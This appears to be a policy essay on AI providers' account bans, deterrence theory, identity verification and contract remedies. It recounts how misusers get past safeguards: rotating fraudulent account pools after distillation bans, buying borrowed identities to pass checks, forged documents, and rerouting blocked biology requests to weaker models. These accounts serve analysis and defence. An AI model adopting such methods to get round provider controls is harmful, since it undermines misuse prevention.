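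Revenue can also affect a provider's decision to ban a customer. EconoTimes, citing Anthropic's stock market filing, reported that customers who broke the company's rules brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A provider loses much more income by banning a large customer than by wrongly banning someone on a cheap subscription, so it has less reason to check the subscriber's ban carefully.

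Having people review appeals would not be expensive for a company of Anthropic's size. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each of the 398,000 appeals, about 32 full-time staff could have handled them in six months. Reviewing all 11.4 million bans at the same rate would have taken more than 900 staff. A provider can therefore reasonably let software make most bans, but it has little excuse for letting software decide the appeals too.

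Providers could also better protect customers' work without slowing down bans. They could block new requests immediately but let a suspended customer download old chats and files until someone has reviewed the case. They would need to withhold inherently dangerous material, such as malware. A subscriber suspended by mistake could then continue their work with another company's model the same day.

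## Whether bans deter

A banned fraudster can switch to another company's model as quickly as a wrongly suspended subscriber can. Anthropic's ban totals therefore don't show how much misuse the closures prevented. A ban can affect misuse in several ways:

- Deterrence: someone who expects a ban decides not to break the rules.
- Incapacitation: someone who has lost an account cannot misuse the model until they find another way in. Criminologists use the same word for the crimes that prisoners cannot commit while they are in prison.
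- Displacement: the misuse moves to another account, provider or model.

If a ban stops Larkfield for a day and its staff then sign up with a competitor, the ban has incapacitated them for a day and displaced the rest of the fraud. It deters only if they, or other fraudsters who hear about it, give up.

### What a ban costs the violator

Economists treat deterrence as a calculation in which people break a rule if they expect to gain more than they lose. For a customer who breaks a usage policy, the expected loss is:

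expected cost = p × (C + D) + q × S

Here p is the chance that the provider catches the customer and closes the account, C is the price of a new account, and D is the loss from the interruption, such as sales missed while a product is down. The chance that a court punishes the customer is q, and S is the size of that punishment in money.

A customer who is unlikely to be caught can still have far more reason to obey than one who probably will be, if a ban would cost the first customer much more. Suppose neither of two hypothetical customers risks going to court. A fraudster has a 90% chance of being banned but can replace the account for $20 without losing any work, so the expected cost is $18. A software firm has only a 10% chance of being banned but would lose $500,000 in business, so its expected cost is $50,000.

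Better detection would add little to the fraudster's expected cost, which would rise by only $2 if the provider caught every fraudster. If a new account cost $200, perhaps because of stricter identity checks, the expected cost would rise to $180. A small risk of prosecution would have a larger effect, since a 0.5% chance of a punishment that the fraudster would pay $200,000 to avoid would add $1,000.

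Whether a ban deters also depends on how much the customer gains from the account. The operators of the fake dating agency that OpenAI banned may have been taking thousands of dollars a day, judging by what they typed into ChatGPT, although OpenAI could not verify this. At $2,000 a day, buying a new $20 account every day would use 1% of their revenue. A fraudster earning that much would treat bans as a running cost.

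Mistaken bans also weaken deterrence. If the software firm had a 2% chance of being banned even when it obeyed every rule, breaking the rules would add only 8 percentage points to the risk, and the expected cost of breaking them would fall from $50,000 to $40,000.

### Certainty, severity and the price of getting caught

Research on crime suggests that the chance of a punishment matters more than its size, though in the formula doubling either has the same effect. The main review of that research is Daniel Nagin's 2013 essay "Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century". The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Justice Department, summarized the essay in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) and called the certainty of getting caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent" than the punishment.

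*Deterrence*, Nagin's later version of the argument, describes some of the evidence. Offenders in Florida face much harsher courts from their 18th birthday, but researchers found no measurable drop in offending at that age. California threatened people who had two serious convictions with 25 years or more in prison for a third. Their arrest rate was about 20% lower than that of a similar group with one such conviction, but the extra imprisonment probably cost far more than the avoided crime was worth.

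This would seem to favour providers, which can catch many violators but cannot punish them heavily. But Nagin added the condition that getting caught must lead to something unpleasant. In one experiment, the immediate threat of even a short jail stay gave people who owed court fines a powerful incentive to pay. A ban does not meet that condition when the customer loses a $20 account and has a spare.

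Nagin also suggested that arrest deters people partly because family and friends disapprove and the person loses social and economic standing. A company with a known brand risks something similar, as FoloToy did when the press covered its suspension. An anonymous scammer doesn't face this risk, because providers seldom name the people behind the accounts they close.

These studies concern police and prisons, so they are only a rough guide to closed accounts. Nagin concluded that lengthening a short prison sentence deters people more than lengthening one that is already long. If the same holds for bans, raising the fraudster's cost from $18 to a few hundred dollars would deter more misuse than making the software firm's ban even more damaging.

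### Distillation after the February disclosure

Distillation, training one model on another's outputs, is normal when a company uses its own models, but Anthropic forbids competitors to do it with Claude. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of running distillation campaigns that produced more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

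Anthropic did not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so these companies had no lawful access for a ban to take away. They risked only their accounts by breaking the rules.

Seven months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described new campaigns by seven Chinese companies, including all three that Anthropic had named in February. The table compares how many exchanges Anthropic attributed to each company.

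| Company | February disclosure | September disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
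| SenseTime | Not named | No count; it bought other people's exchanges with Claude |

The counts cover different lengths of time, and Anthropic improved its detection between the two disclosures, so the increase may be smaller than it looks. Only Anthropic has the traffic data behind them, and it competes with these companies. Even so, bans and public accusations did not stop DeepSeek or Moonshot.

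Alibaba's campaign was the largest Anthropic had measured, peaking at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. At a hypothetical price of $20 per account, replacing the first pool would have cost about $100,000. Over 151 million exchanges, that adds less than a tenth of a cent per exchange to the charge for usage.

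Reducing what the violator gains seems to have worked better in one case. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then moved the campaign to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, which they considered less well protected, so the safeguards deterred only the attack on Fable.

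Anthropic applied the same idea to its models' step-by-step reasoning, which is especially valuable for training a competing model. Claude now produces a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful to copy. Unlike a ban, this also reduces the gain from accounts that Anthropic hasn't detected.

### Stolen keys and resold access

Someone who uses a stolen API key pays neither for the account nor for its loss. The rightful owner does.

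Anthropic described attackers who probably belonged to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. They used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack further organisations, including a French retail chain. In spring 2026 a French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks entirely on stolen keys. The activist got into the internal systems of at least 14 of 42 targets. The thieves had taken all these keys from customers' systems, not Anthropic's.

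A stolen key also hides the attacker, because the misuse appears to come from the key's owner. An ordinary ban therefore punishes the victim, while cancelling only the key stops the attacker only until they steal another. Victims can suffer large losses either way. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) reported that a software architect was billed $25,000 for usage he had not authorised, and that another organisation's bill reached nearly $1 million before anyone stopped the fraud.

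Kirk works for Okta, which sells identity security and so benefits from concern about account theft. His investigation is still useful because it is independent of the AI providers and looks at the market from the seller's side. One collection of stolen data, released in August 2026, came from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries. It contained thousands of valid login sessions for technology and AI services, and dozens of working API keys. Resellers offered access to AI models at discounts of sometimes 70% to 90%. One accidentally exposed data showing nearly 900 active users.

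If bans had made unauthorised access scarce, resellers would probably charge more than the provider does. Instead, their discounts would bring a $200 subscription down to between $20 and $60, so a banned customer who turned to a reseller could pay less than before. The discounts do not prove that bans are useless, because resellers who rely on stolen accounts and free promotional credits have low costs whatever the provider does. Kirk's figures also do not show how many buyers had lost an account. Many probably just wanted a lower price or lived in a country where the provider does not sell.

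Buyers of resold access also take a risk. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly supplied a different model and stole its customers' login details. Other resellers record their customers' conversations and sell them to AI companies as training data. These risks may deter a business with secrets to protect much more than the price of a new account does.

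### Operators who come back

Specific deterrence is criminologists' term for a punishment's effect on the offender's own later behaviour. Nagin and his co-authors found little sign of it from imprisonment, which either made no difference to reoffending or slightly increased it compared with milder sentences.

The providers' own cases contain many repeat offenders. Nimmo and colleagues wrote that scammers, especially those in large scam centres, very often try to start again with a few changes after a disruption. After WhatsApp banned one network's fake investment groups, the scammers drafted messages telling their victims that a competitor had falsely reported the groups.

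In October 2024 OpenAI reported that it had disrupted "Stop News", a Russian influence operation that ran fake news sites about Africa and Britain. By 2025 the operators were back on ChatGPT, promoting the same sites. The earlier disruption may have changed their methods. They generated far fewer images, and VIGINUM, a French government agency that tracks foreign disinformation, also noticed a sharp fall in images after OpenAI and Meta published their findings. The operators put more effort into video, which they apparently made with other companies' tools.

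Some bans interrupt access for only days. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe joint pain, to change how it spreads and evades the immune system. Anthropic traced the request to a service that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models in countries where Anthropic does not sell. It banned all the accounts it had found and worked with partners to take down the supporting network. The operator regained access within days, and later versions of the service sent sensitive biology questions to more permissive models.

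Banning one account would have done little to stop a man in Bangladesh who used 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news. The Tumbler Ridge attacker in Canada had another ChatGPT account besides the one OpenAI had banned.

This evidence does not show how often banned users return. A provider can count only the returns it detects, and a user who comes back unnoticed looks the same as one who has quit. Anthropic also chose its cases because they were notable or new, and warned that they were not typical. Persistent, well-organised offenders are probably overrepresented, since there is little to write about a casual offender who gives up after one ban.

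Recognising a returning operator is difficult even with good evidence. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that one network posted images of the Philippine president that an earlier Chinese operation had also used. OpenAI concluded that this was not enough to prove a connection.

The people behind the accounts do seem to think about punishment by the state. Workers at a scam centre, probably in Myanmar, asked ChatGPT about the criminal penalties for running online scams. A few questions are weak evidence, but they suggest that q and S matter even to people who treat bans as routine.

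### Moving to another model

Operators also move from one AI provider to another. Nimmo and colleagues connected an influence operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025 to the people behind "A2Z", which OpenAI had disrupted the year before, a link neither company could have established from its own records alone.

Some operators use several providers at once, so a ban by one removes only part of the operation. A China-based studio built more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, it used Claude to write about 2.36 million messages as more than 4,700 invented people, who talked with at least 25,000 real users. Other companies' models handled the pictures and suggested replies for the people the studio had hired. Anthropic banned the studio's accounts and shared its findings with other AI companies so they could act on the parts of the operation that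 used their models.

Sharing information of this kind raises the chance of detection across the whole market. A tip from OpenAI about an operator who had returned to its platform led Anthropic to discover a campaign of fake grassroots posts in Kenya.

Users can move to other tools without being banned. In October 2025 a user with ties to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI found matching posts online, none of which had attracted much attention, and concluded that the operation had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user also described colleagues running Chinese models on their own computers, where no provider could refuse a request or close an account.

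Other operators keep using American models even though they could choose Chinese ones. OpenAI noted the irony that two Chinese groups had used ChatGPT to attack American technology policy, but could not establish why they chose it. They may have found it better at English or more convenient. If so, a ban that drives them to another model still leaves them with a tool that is worse at English or less convenient.

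When blocked users switch to another model, the benefit of blocking them depends on how much weaker that model is. A researcher outside the United States spent several weeks in 2026 using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Safeguards on Anthropic's stronger models blocked such work, so the researcher used two of its weaker ones. Anthropic estimated that the weaker models' help was mostly clerical and much less valuable than a stronger model's would have been. This benefit will shrink as models with few or no safeguards improve.

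A late ban may not stop anyone, because the provider cannot take back what its model has already produced. Anthropic banned a group in northern Yemen that had used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. By then the group had built a simulation toolkit that worked without Claude. Banning quickly therefore matters even when the ban won't deter anyone.

### Evidence from social platforms

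Outsiders can study bans by social platforms more easily than bans by AI providers, because posts are public and researchers can follow users from one account or site to another.

*You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan et al., 2017) examined what happened after Reddit closed two hateful forums in 2015. More of the forums' users than expected left Reddit. Those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%, and the other forums they joined did not become noticeably more hateful. At least on Reddit, the closures reduced hate speech.

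Some communities move to their own site after a platform acts against them. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2021), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, followed two that left Reddit in this way, one of Donald Trump's supporters and one of "incels", men who blame women for their lack of sexual partners. Both became less active and attracted fewer newcomers, but the Trump supporters who moved showed more signs of hostility and radicalisation than before.

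These findings probably overstate what a ban from an AI service would achieve against a fraudster. Reddit users lose their audience when their forum closes, but Larkfield needs only a tool that writes polite letters, and several companies sell one. The comparison with Reddit is closer for customers who have built something on one service that they can't easily replace, such as a business that has spent a year adapting its software to a particular model.

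Wikipedia is a closer comparison for people who return under new names. In *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*, Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022) studied 8,551 pairs of accounts, each made up of a banned editor's account and a later one by the same person. The new accounts resembled the old ones in their usernames, the pages they edited and their writing style. AI providers could probably use similar habits to detect returning scammers, since a scammer tends to need the same kind of letter each time. But a banned scammer, unlike a banned Wikipedia editor, can continue at another provider, which may never have seen those habits.

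The effect of bans on ordinary companies is the hardest to observe, because a firm that drops a risky product after reading the usage policy doesn't appear in anyone's figures. Anthropic earned some of its 2026 revenue from customers who broke its rules, so the threat of a ban did not stop everyone. Its estimate of that revenue does not show how much more such customers would have brought in without the threat.

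Providers could measure some of this. They could publish the proportion of banned paying customers whom they link to a new account within, say, 90 days. For minor first offences, a provider could randomly assign customers a warning or a week's suspension, then compare how often each group broke the rules again. Customers who moved to a competitor would still appear to have reformed unless the two companies compared records.

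## Identity checks on customers

A banned customer who returns with a new card and email address looks like a new customer. Providers can make returning harder with know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish a customer's identity before or during service. Banks already use these checks, and AI providers have begun to adopt them.

### What a check establishes

A full check on a business covers several questions, and each needs its own evidence.

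| Question | Usual evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a real person? | Government photo ID and a live selfie | The person may be acting for someone else |
| Does the company exist? | Legal name, address and registration number | A registered company may do no real business |
| Where is the customer? | Network address, payment card, official address | A VPN, which routes traffic through another country, hides the location |
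| Who owns the company? | Share records and the company's own statements | Owners can hold shares in another person's name |

To check a person's identity, software first examines an identity document for signs of forgery. It then turns the document's portrait and a selfie into templates, which are sets of numbers describing each face, and measures how similar they are. Liveness detection also looks for signs that the camera is pointing at a living person and not at a photograph. A pass means that someone who resembles the portrait on an apparently genuine document was holding the phone, but somebody else may use the account afterwards.

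No identity check establishes what the customer will do. Larkfield could pass by registering a real company and putting forward a director with no criminal record. OpenAI may ask an organisation about its activities, but Larkfield would call itself a law firm. That false answer might help a prosecutor later.

### Anthropic's checks

Anthropic introduced identity checks for Claude users in April 2026. It chose Persona, which also checks ages for ChatGPT, and said the checks applied to a "small number of cases", according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. The checks were meant to address underage use as well as misuse. According to Gizmodo, Anthropic had announced in December 2025 that it would flag users who seemed to be under 18 and close their accounts.

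Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists the current requirements. An individual needs a physical government photo ID and a phone with a camera, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic rejects scans, expired documents and digital IDs. Someone who verifies an organisation must also supply its legal name, address and registration number, a check that Anthropic added after the launch.

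Anthropic may ask users for ID when they try certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity" checks, or for other safety and compliance reasons. It does not name the capabilities, as Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* points out. This makes the checks harder for fraudsters to avoid, but it also means honest customers can't tell whether a project will depend on passing one.

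Persona collects and holds the documents and selfies. Anthropic's staff can view them on Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal, but Anthropic does not copy the images to its own systems.

Anthropic published a revised privacy policy on 8 June 2026, effective 8 July. It allows the company to ask some users for a scan of a passport or driving licence, a selfie and a facial geometry template. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* limits the change to its consumer plans, Free, Pro and Max. Business customers' contracts already require them to cooperate with such requests.

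Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman said the new policy concerned a small subset of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and would let them appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). Showing a passport is better than losing the account for an adult whom software has mistaken for a 15-year-old. An ID check would do little for a crime novelist whose violent chapter triggered a classifier, because that dispute is about the text and not the writer's identity. The triggers for ID checks on Anthropic's help page also cover more users than the small group Aciman described.

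### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI began verifying organisations on its API in April 2025. To use the most advanced models, a business needed someone to present a government ID from a supported country, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025).

OpenAI has since expanded its verification process. The October 2026 version of *API Organization Verification* separates business verification from identity verification, and a product may require one or both. OpenAI may check a company's details against official registration or tax records and screen the company for risk. Each person can verify only one account or organisation.

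A customer who fails the identity check can keep its existing access. The check therefore controls access to extra products but does little against a banned fraudster who needs only an ordinary model. OpenAI also occasionally asks individual users for government ID, and its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* allows no exceptions.

On some dangerous subjects, customers can get fewer refusals by giving the provider information about themselves. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 to let security professionals verify their identity and have less of their defensive work blocked. Its Life Science Research Special Access Program, announced with GPT-5 in August 2025, offers a less restricted model to vetted institutions in fields such as biodefence. Ordinary verification does not give access to every such programme, since OpenAI may require a separate review.

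Identity checks help providers judge requests that look the same whoever sends them. For example, a hospital's security team and an attacker might both ask how to get past a particular login page. The checks can't rule out a dishonest employee or a thief with the hospital's password. The fewer requests the model refuses from a verified account, the more that account is worth stealing, so providers still need to monitor verified customers.

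Google relies more on accounts and payments. Developers who use the Gemini API need a Google account and must be adults in a supported region. They get higher usage limits by adding a billing account and building up a payment history. The payment details give Google a name, but if the card is stolen, that name belongs to the victim.

### Location and ownership

Anthropic's terms incorporate its Supported Regions Policy, which lists the countries where people may use Claude. The list excludes China and Russia. In September 2025 Anthropic extended the restriction to companies elsewhere that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in unsupported regions. Anthropic said some groups had continued to use its services through subsidiaries in other countries, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). The Decoder reported that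 Anthropic also argued that authoritarian governments can force companies to share data and work with intelligence agencies.

The list of countries did not change between May and November 2026, when Russian media announced a "new" ban, according to Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026). The rules exclude people physically in an unsupported region, companies registered there and their employees abroad, and companies controlled by people or organisations from such a region. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) described the test for this last group as a majority stake or control.

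Those two tests can give different results. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a software firm in Germany. Multiplying the shares gives the Chinese company 36% of the German firm, which is less than half. But the Chinese company can direct the holding company, which can direct the German firm, so the German firm is under Chinese control and probably cannot use Claude.

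Anthropic could not learn any of this from the German firm's registration number. It would have to trace the shares through records in three countries or trust what the firm told it. The owners of American companies can be even harder to trace, because many states do not record them. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted domestic companies from a law that would have made them report their owners to the federal government.

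An ownership rule also does not stop a company that hides its name. Alibaba was an obvious target of the September 2025 rule, yet it ran the largest distillation campaign that Anthropic reported in 2026.

A passport shows citizenship, so it is poor evidence for rules about where customers live or who employs them. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reported that users complained in October 2026 that Anthropic had closed their accounts immediately after they uploaded Russian passports. One was living in New Zealand, a supported country, on a four-year visa, and others were in Georgia and Armenia.

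Anthropic had not commented, and its region policy does not mention nationality. A letter to the user in Georgia referred to staff-reviewed signals that broke the usage policy, but did not specify the violation. These users may have come under suspicion for other reasons, and the document check may have been only the last step. Some people with Chinese passports passed the check. If Anthropic closed the New Zealand account because of the passport, the user might have a discrimination claim, because New Zealand's Human Rights Act covers citizenship.

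Anthropic's help page has become less specific about the reasons for a ban after identity verification. An earlier version listed signing up from an unsupported location and being under 18 among the reasons. The current version gives only repeated violations of the usage policy or terms of service as examples.

### What the law requires

American banks check customers' identities because the law requires it. Under rules that implement section 326 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, a bank must obtain a new personal customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, and then verify the person's identity. For most companies, it must also identify anyone who owns 25% or more of the company and one person who controls it. Regulators can fine a bank that fails to do so.

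No general US statute requires AI providers to check their customers' identities. Sanctions law forbids American companies to deal with people on government blacklists, which gives providers good reason to screen names, but it does not prescribe an ID check. The EU's AI Act does not require providers of general-purpose models to identify their customers either, though the voluntary code of practice that accompanies it suggests limiting API access to vetted users as one possible safeguard.

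Since January 2023, China's rules on "deep synthesis", which covers AI-generated text, images and sound, have required providers to verify users' real identities, for example through a phone or ID number.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a similar rule for cloud companies. American companies that rent out computing infrastructure, and foreign resellers of their services, would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers by collecting details such as names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce could have exempted companies with good enough programmes against abuse.

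The public comment period closed in April 2024, and more than a year later Commerce had not issued a final rule. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden order behind the reporting duty for AI training. The identity checks were based on a separate order that Trump signed in January 2021.

The rule would probably not have affected Larkfield even if the firm were foreign, because the rule covered services on which customers run their own software, such as rented servers, and a subscription to a finished model doesn't allow that. It would have covered a foreign group that ran an open-weight model on rented American chips, where no AI provider checks the users.

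In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require companies that rent out large amounts of computing power to identify customers who use enough of it to train the most advanced models. The government would set the threshold and adjust it over time so that the checks did not apply to ordinary customers. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers to the government.

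Their argument is that an exporter cannot easily take back a chip it has shipped, while a cloud company can measure how much computing power a customer uses and cut off access at any time. The scheme could also close a gap in export controls, which let a company that may not buy advanced chips rent them instead. It depends on other countries adopting similar rules, since a customer could otherwise rent abroad. It could also miss a customer who split a large job among several companies, unless those companies compared records. It would do nothing about fraud or propaganda, which need far less computing power than training a model does.

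The US House of Representatives has twice passed the Remote Access Security Act, most recently in January 2026. The bill would let the Commerce Department apply export controls to chips that customers use over the internet. A cloud company could hardly obey such controls without knowing who its customers were, though the bill does not require ID checks. The GUARD Act, which senators introduced in October 2025, would make chatbot companies verify users' ages.

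When US government export controls barred foreign users from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone because it had no immediate way to verify who its users were, according to Techzine. Anthropic's current checks would only partly solve that problem, because the company accepts driving licences, and an American licence usually does not show whether its holder is a citizen.

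### Borrowed identities and shared accounts

A verified identity lets a provider ban a person rather than just an account. For products that require an ID, OpenAI's limit of one organisation per person would give Larkfield's four staff four attempts before they needed somebody else's documents. The provider would also have a real name to give the police, which could raise the risk of prosecution, the part of the deterrence formula that fraudsters seem to take most seriously.

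A market in other people's documents weakens both benefits. In Russia, intermediaries reportedly pay migrant workers from Central Asia to pass the identity check for someone else's account. Life.ru's *В России появился теневой бизнес на подтверждении аккаунтов Claude* (2026) repeats a report from the Telegram channel Baza and gives a price of 4,000 to 5,000 roubles. One channel's report is weak evidence of the market's size, but a price in the tens of dollars is plausible for a few minutes' work.

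If a borrowed identity added $50 to the price of a new account, the expected cost to the fraudster in the earlier example would rise from $18 to $63. That might discourage someone who makes a little money from spam, but not an operation as profitable as the fake dating agency appeared to be. Police who traced a borrowed passport would find the worker who lent it, who might at best be able to describe the intermediary.

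Customers can also pass identity checks with forged documents. In 2024 the news site 404 Media used a computer-generated identity document to pass a check at OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Requiring a physical document, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, makes this harder, and so does requiring a live selfie.

When customers come through a reseller, the AI provider may have verified only the reseller. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required model routers and gateways, which pass users' requests directly to its models, to obtain its approval. They must meet its safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations. According to a column on the Chinese site DoNews, they must also keep out users whom another such platform has banned. Routers and gateways can attach a safety identifier to each user's requests, so that OpenAI can tell users apart without learning who they are.

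For a ban to follow a user in this way, the platforms need to recognise the same person. If each platform invents its own identifier, a user who moves between them will appear to OpenAI as two different people. The platforms could derive a shared code from the user's passport number, but then they would all have to check passports. An email address would be less intrusive, but a banned user could replace it much more easily.

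### The cost to honest customers

Identity checks create collections of documents that thieves want, and customers can't change their faces after a theft as they could a password. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at a customer-service contractor might have exposed the ID photos of about 70,000 users. Many had submitted the photos to appeal decisions about their age, much as users flagged by Anthropic can now do. Persona, which was not the contractor involved, holds the same kind of material for many companies. SC Media reported that critics have objected to how long Persona keeps data.

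The law protects facial data more strictly than most other information. Illinois treats face geometry as protected biometric information, the Miami Herald noted. Companies there need written consent to collect it, and people can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Under the GDPR, a company that uses biometric data to identify someone normally needs the person's explicit consent. That consent must be freely given, which is doubtful if refusing means losing a work account.

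Some people cannot pass a check because they have no official proof of identity, a group the World Bank has estimated at about 850 million. Others have documents the software cannot handle. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer described using a Taiwanese ID in Chinese with an account in English. The system reported a mismatch and did not allow another attempt, even after the developer changed the account name to match an English-language passport. According to OpenAI's instructions, results cannot be changed manually.

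How many honest people a provider excludes depends on whom it checks. In the earlier example, 100 of one million accounts belong to violators. If one honest user in ten cannot or will not show ID, checking everyone would shut out about 100,000 honest people. Checking only the accounts that the classifier flagged would shut out about 500 and still check 95 of the 100 violators. Larkfield might pass either way, so the extra 99,500 exclusions would achieve very little.

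Anonymity matters most to people who have reason to fear a government. Anthropic says it shares verification data only with its fraud prevention partners, unless valid legal process requires otherwise. A journalist using a chatbot to organise notes on official corruption may not want any company to hold a passport scan that a court could order it to hand over.

Identity checks are also harder for exiles, whose documents come from the government they fled. Belarus stopped issuing passports at its embassies in 2023, so an exile may have to choose between letting a passport expire and making a dangerous trip home to renew it. Anthropic does not accept expired documents. It might accept a residence card from the new country, but recent arrivals may not have one yet.

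Providers can limit this harm by asking for documents only when knowing who the customer is would change their decision. OpenAI lets unverified customers keep the access they already have, which is a reasonable model. An exile could still use a chatbot to write job applications, and only someone who wanted help with hacking tools or viruses would need to show a passport.

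## Contract remedies and lawsuits against users

A provider that has checked a customer's identity knows whom to sue and could in principle claim damages for any breach of its usage policy. But providers close millions of accounts and hardly ever sue users, partly because American courts may not enforce their terms and partly because a lawsuit tends to cost far more than it recovers.

### What the contracts allow

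OpenAI, Anthropic and the large cloud companies can all suspend a customer without going to court. Google Cloud's standard agreement has long given customers 24 hours to correct a violation before Google suspends them, while Amazon Web Services can suspend a customer in breach as soon as it gives notice.

The contracts also require business customers to police their own users. Amazon has long required customers to cut off any user they know to be breaking the rules. Microsoft's customer agreement makes the customer responsible for its users' violations and forbids working around a product's technical limits. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) quotes these terms in its lawsuit against a group that misused its AI services. Microsoft's code of conduct for generative AI also requires customers' apps to have strong limits on inputs and outputs and to detect fraudulent behaviour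 by users. A tutoring company that skipped these precautions would be in breach even if no pupil misused its app.

Software companies use audit clauses to find customers who run more copies than they paid for. AI providers need these clauses less because the evidence is usually in their own logs. Customers with zero data retention are the exception, so Anthropic's right to ask reasonable questions about a customer's use is most valuable with them.

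If a third party sues the provider over what a customer did, the provider can invoke the customer's indemnity, a promise to cover the provider's losses. In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) surveyed the terms of 86 AI tools and found indemnities in virtually all of them. A user can owe money under such a clause even after an innocent mistake, such as generating an image that infringes a copyright.

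The survey also suggests that AI providers keep the option of suing in court more often than other online businesses do. 51% of the terms required arbitration, compared with 66% in an earlier study of other industries, and many of the arbitration clauses exempted disputes over intellectual property. Most of the terms also required users to bring or defend disputes in the provider's home jurisdiction, which makes suing cheaper for the provider and defending a claim more expensive for a user who lives far away.

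### Why providers do not fine their customers

A provider could avoid proving its losses by setting a fixed charge for misuse in its contract. The social network X does this for scraping, the automated copying of posts. Under terms that took effect in November 2024, someone who breaks the rules by collecting more than a million posts in 24 hours owes X $15,000 per million. None of the major AI providers appears to set a similar charge for breaking its usage policy. OpenAI's power to cancel prepaid credit comes closest, but the amount lost depends on how much credit the customer has left.

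Lawyers call a sum like X's liquidated damages. American courts generally enforce it if the loss was hard to estimate in advance and the sum was a reasonable forecast. If the sum is far higher than any likely loss, courts treat it as a penalty and refuse to enforce it, because contract law is meant to compensate people for broken promises and punishment is left to the state. The state must prove its case and respect the defendant's procedural rights, and a company that could fine its customers would avoid those requirements.

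X can at least point to a market price for its posts, because it sells access to them. When it introduced the charge for scraping, its developer plan for a million posts a month cost $5,000. A scraper could object that the charge was three times that price, and X could answer that scraping also burdens its servers.

An AI provider would find it harder to justify the amount of a charge. Larkfield's victims lose money because of its letters, but the provider loses very little and earns a fee for each one, so a charge of $1,000 per letter would look like a penalty. The provider could more easily defend a charge of a few hundred dollars for the cost of investigating an account. But if Larkfield had paid with a stolen card, the bill would go to the card's owner.

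English courts are more tolerant of such charges. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a free car park, although the overstay had cost the operator nothing. The court accepted that the operator had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces free and that the charge was not out of proportion to it. An AI provider could argue that it has a similar interest in keeping fraudsters out. Its case would be weaker against consumers in the EU, because the Unfair Contract Terms Directive lists disproportionately high compensation among the terms that may be unfair.

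### Whether the customer agreed

A provider that claims damages must first show that the customer accepted the terms. American courts decide this largely by looking at the design of the sign-up page, and Henderson and Lemley distinguish three designs:

- Clickwrap: the user must tick a box or click a button to accept the terms. Courts enforce these agreements.
- Browsewrap: the terms are somewhere on the website, and the company treats anyone who uses the site as having accepted them. Courts generally do not enforce these.
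- Sign-in wrap: a notice near the sign-up button states that continuing means accepting the terms. Courts enforce some of these and reject others, depending on how noticeable the notice is.

Henderson and Lemley considered this a low bar that many AI companies already met. When they wrote, Claude required new users to accept its terms, and ChatGPT used a sign-in wrap.

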